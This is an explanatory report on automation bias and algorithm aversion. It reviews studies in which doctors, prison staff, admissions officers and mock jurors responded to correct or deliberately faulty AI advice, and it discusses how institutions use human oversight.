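False alarms from AI seem to mislead experienced scan readers less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't establish that experience fully protects readers.

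### Explanations that didn't expose the error

Regulators often ask developers to explain how a model reaches its answers, so that doctors can notice bad reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states whether such explanations help. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

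Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The table shows the change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

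| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps made a difference of about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). They might help somewhat, but they clearly didn't undo the damage. Some highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from such a heatmap, a doctor would have to realise that the model was using the bones to guess the patient's age.

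A hospital might adopt a model that sometimes misleads its doctors because the model can still raise their average accuracy. If the measured effects held in practice, predictions without heatmaps would do so as long as fewer than about one in five were biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2). But a biased model's mistakes don't fall evenly across patients. If it fails mainly on those over 80, they may receive worse diagnoses while the hospital's average improves.

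### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

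Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but only three had faulty recommendations. If the errors did no harm in the other three, they lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, yet about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

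The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without it. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did make that comparison. Some of its 50 physicians had access to a language model and the others had only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

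The physicians in the 2024 trial gained little from a tool that outperformed them, while those in Pakistan became less accurate when they used wrong advice. Both results could arise if doctors can't reliably tell good advice from bad. The first could also have arisen because the physicians asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. A written case gives the model all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor at a bedside must find them and may notice something that never gets recorded.

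Showing doctors how reliable each AI answer is likely to be can help them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

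The traffic light may work less well in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same mistakes. But different models tend to share the errors they make on their own, so all three might give a green light to a case that misled ChatGPT.

### When people distrust the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of automation bias, known as algorithm aversion. In a review of this research, Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its forecasts, even when it still outperformed the available human. But in 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to equivalent advice from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation.

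The difference arises partly because some people have seen the algorithm make mistakes and others have not. A manager who watches an algorithm handle 20 cases and counts two mistakes might go back to relying on her staff, who would have made three, because nobody was counting theirs. Someone who has never seen the algorithm fail has no such reason to drop it. Expertise may matter too, because experts can fall back on their own judgment, while lay people have only the advice.

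If people distrust an algorithm because they have seen its mistakes, staff and managers could reach opposite views of the same tool. A nurse sees each false sepsis alert, while the executive who bought the software may see only its average accuracy. This would fit several of the hospital disputes, but these experiments didn't compare staff with managers.

People who say they distrust an algorithm may still follow its advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts thought less of advice from a machine but made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong. An expert's low opinion of a tool is therefore weak evidence that she catches its mistakes.

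### Monitors who missed the worst recommendations

Institutions often answer critics by saying that a person can correct the algorithm. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in an online experiment with 292 people. Participants had to make predictions and could delegate them to an algorithm or to an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation they received, while others could adjust it.

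Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. They were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to adjust them when the recommendations were least accurate, and decisions became less accurate overall.

One possible explanation is that cases that are hard for an algorithm are often hard for people too. A monitor who isn't confident in her own estimate may leave a bad recommendation alone and adjust one that was nearly right. The call screeners in Allegheny County handled faulty scores better, perhaps because they could open the family's records and find what the model had missed. The participants in the online experiment weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that expert oversight generally fails.

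Software design may also discourage disagreement. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that the system gives its assessment first, and the user then presses one button to confirm it or another to change it. Users agree with it 96.8% of the time.

That figure alone doesn't prove automation bias, because staff should agree with the system often if most of its assessments are sound. Staff never record their own view before seeing the system's assessment, so the prison service can't tell whether they agree with it or just defer to it. It could ask staff to enter their own assessment first in a random sample of cases, then compare the rate of agreement with the rate in other cases.

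### A field experiment in university admissions

The admissions study by Lee and colleagues tested professionals in their ordinary work. Officers saw scores from one of two models, chosen at random. The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by an average of about two steps on a ten-step scale.

Showing the more favourable score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The study makes it unlikely that officers simply followed the score, but it doesn't rule out a smaller influence that would matter to applicants.

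The result could mean that the officers paid little attention to the scores, or that they used them but ignored small differences. Nobody told them that a second model had scored the applicant differently, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a warning that a score was uncertain.

The university also gave its officers unusual freedom. It described the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and it never admitted, rejected or advanced anyone on the score alone. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. A naviHealth case manager who risked dismissal for missing a target was far less free to ignore a prediction, so the admissions result is weak evidence of how people in her position behave.

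### The liability of disagreeing

Fear of a lawsuit could make a doctor follow an AI system even when she thinks it is wrong. In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,334 American adults, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The percentages below are the shares of jurors who held the radiologist liable. They come from a summary by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

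| Missed condition | AI had found it | AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each case, but jurors judged it more harshly when an AI system had been right. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could be worse off than one who misses it without AI.

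This creates an incentive to follow the AI's warnings even when most are false. At the rates in the Norwegian breast screening study, a radiologist who clears 1,000 women despite top AI scores is right more than 990 times, but for each cancer she misses, a lawyer can show the jury that the AI had flagged the scan. If she recalls all 1,000, more than 990 healthy women have unnecessary tests, but few are likely to sue her.

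Radiologists also have an incentive to agree with the AI when it finds nothing, because missing something the AI also missed is safer for them than missing something it caught. Dratsch has suggested that people may resist automation bias better if they feel accountable for their own decisions. But the jury results suggest that a doctor who expects to be blamed mainly for disagreeing with the AI may defer to it more.

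When the researchers told jurors that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had missed the bleed too. A hospital that measures how often its AI raises false alarms could give its doctors a better defence when they override it.

Having radiologists review each scan twice may also help. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which the researchers varied how many times a radiologist had reviewed a scan before missing a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53% after two. But a second review takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. According to AJMC (2026), the study can't predict the outcomes of real cases.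 Real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and then argue with one another.

Both experiments measured how people assign blame. Neither observed radiologists changing their behaviour, so the claim that doctors respond by following the AI is an inference from the results on blame.

### From the laboratory to the organisation

Wrong advice was much more common in these experiments than it would be with many tools in use. It made up 30% of the suggestions in the second mammography set, half of the faulty group's recommendations in the Pakistan trial and nearly half of the suggestions in the Nottingham study. Researchers need frequent errors to measure the effect of wrong advice with few participants, but that effect might be larger or smaller if errors were rare. People might notice an unusual answer more easily, or they might stop checking after a long run of correct ones.

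By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One possible reason is that a risk score covers only part of what a judge must decide, and the judge may have other information and aims. In radiology, the AI system is used on the same image and for the same question as the radiologist, so its answer can directly replace hers. Automation bias is therefore probably a greater danger where a tool supplies the complete answer and the expert has little time to form one.

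Institutions can prefer an algorithm for reasons other than automation bias. The Australian officials who removed the aged care assessors' override were choosing a general rule, which they said would make decisions consistent between applicants, rather than accepting a doubtful answer about one person. Other institutions had reasons to save money or time. The Department of Veterans Affairs' claims classifier saved labour, the Iowa school district said its staff couldn't read every book, and the admissions office had more applications to read after losing most of its standardised test scores.

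These motives come from what institutions said and did, and a stated motive may be incomplete. One way to test a motive is to check whether the institution did the other things it would require. A department that wanted consistency above all would make sure its assessors recorded the same needs in the same way, but the Australian Ombudsman found that the health department hadn't checked whether all its assessors had the required qualifications. This doesn't prove that consistency was a pretext, since the department may have just supervised its contractors badly.

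The cancelled humanities grants suggest that officials also use AI to justify decisions they already want to make. If DOGE had trusted ChatGPT's labels, it would have spared many of the grants that ChatGPT didn't label, but it cancelled most of those too. This is stronger evidence of motive than an official's own explanation, because it shows how officials acted both when the output supported cancellation and when it didn't.

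Human oversight can serve an institution's interests. Lee and colleagues cite research by Ben Green, who found that governments' oversight requirements have repeatedly lent legitimacy to algorithms without fixing their underlying problems. Sele and Chugunova's experiment may help explain this, since people accepted an algorithm more readily when they could adjust it. The experiment didn't address whether managers add human reviewers to gain that acceptance.

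Researchers could test organisational motives more directly by showing some managers a tool's error rate, others its expected savings and a third group both, then comparing how many in each group would adopt the tool or forbid staff to override it. If the savings changed managers' choices much more than the error rate did, better evidence of accuracy would do little on its own to settle disputes between institutions and their experts.
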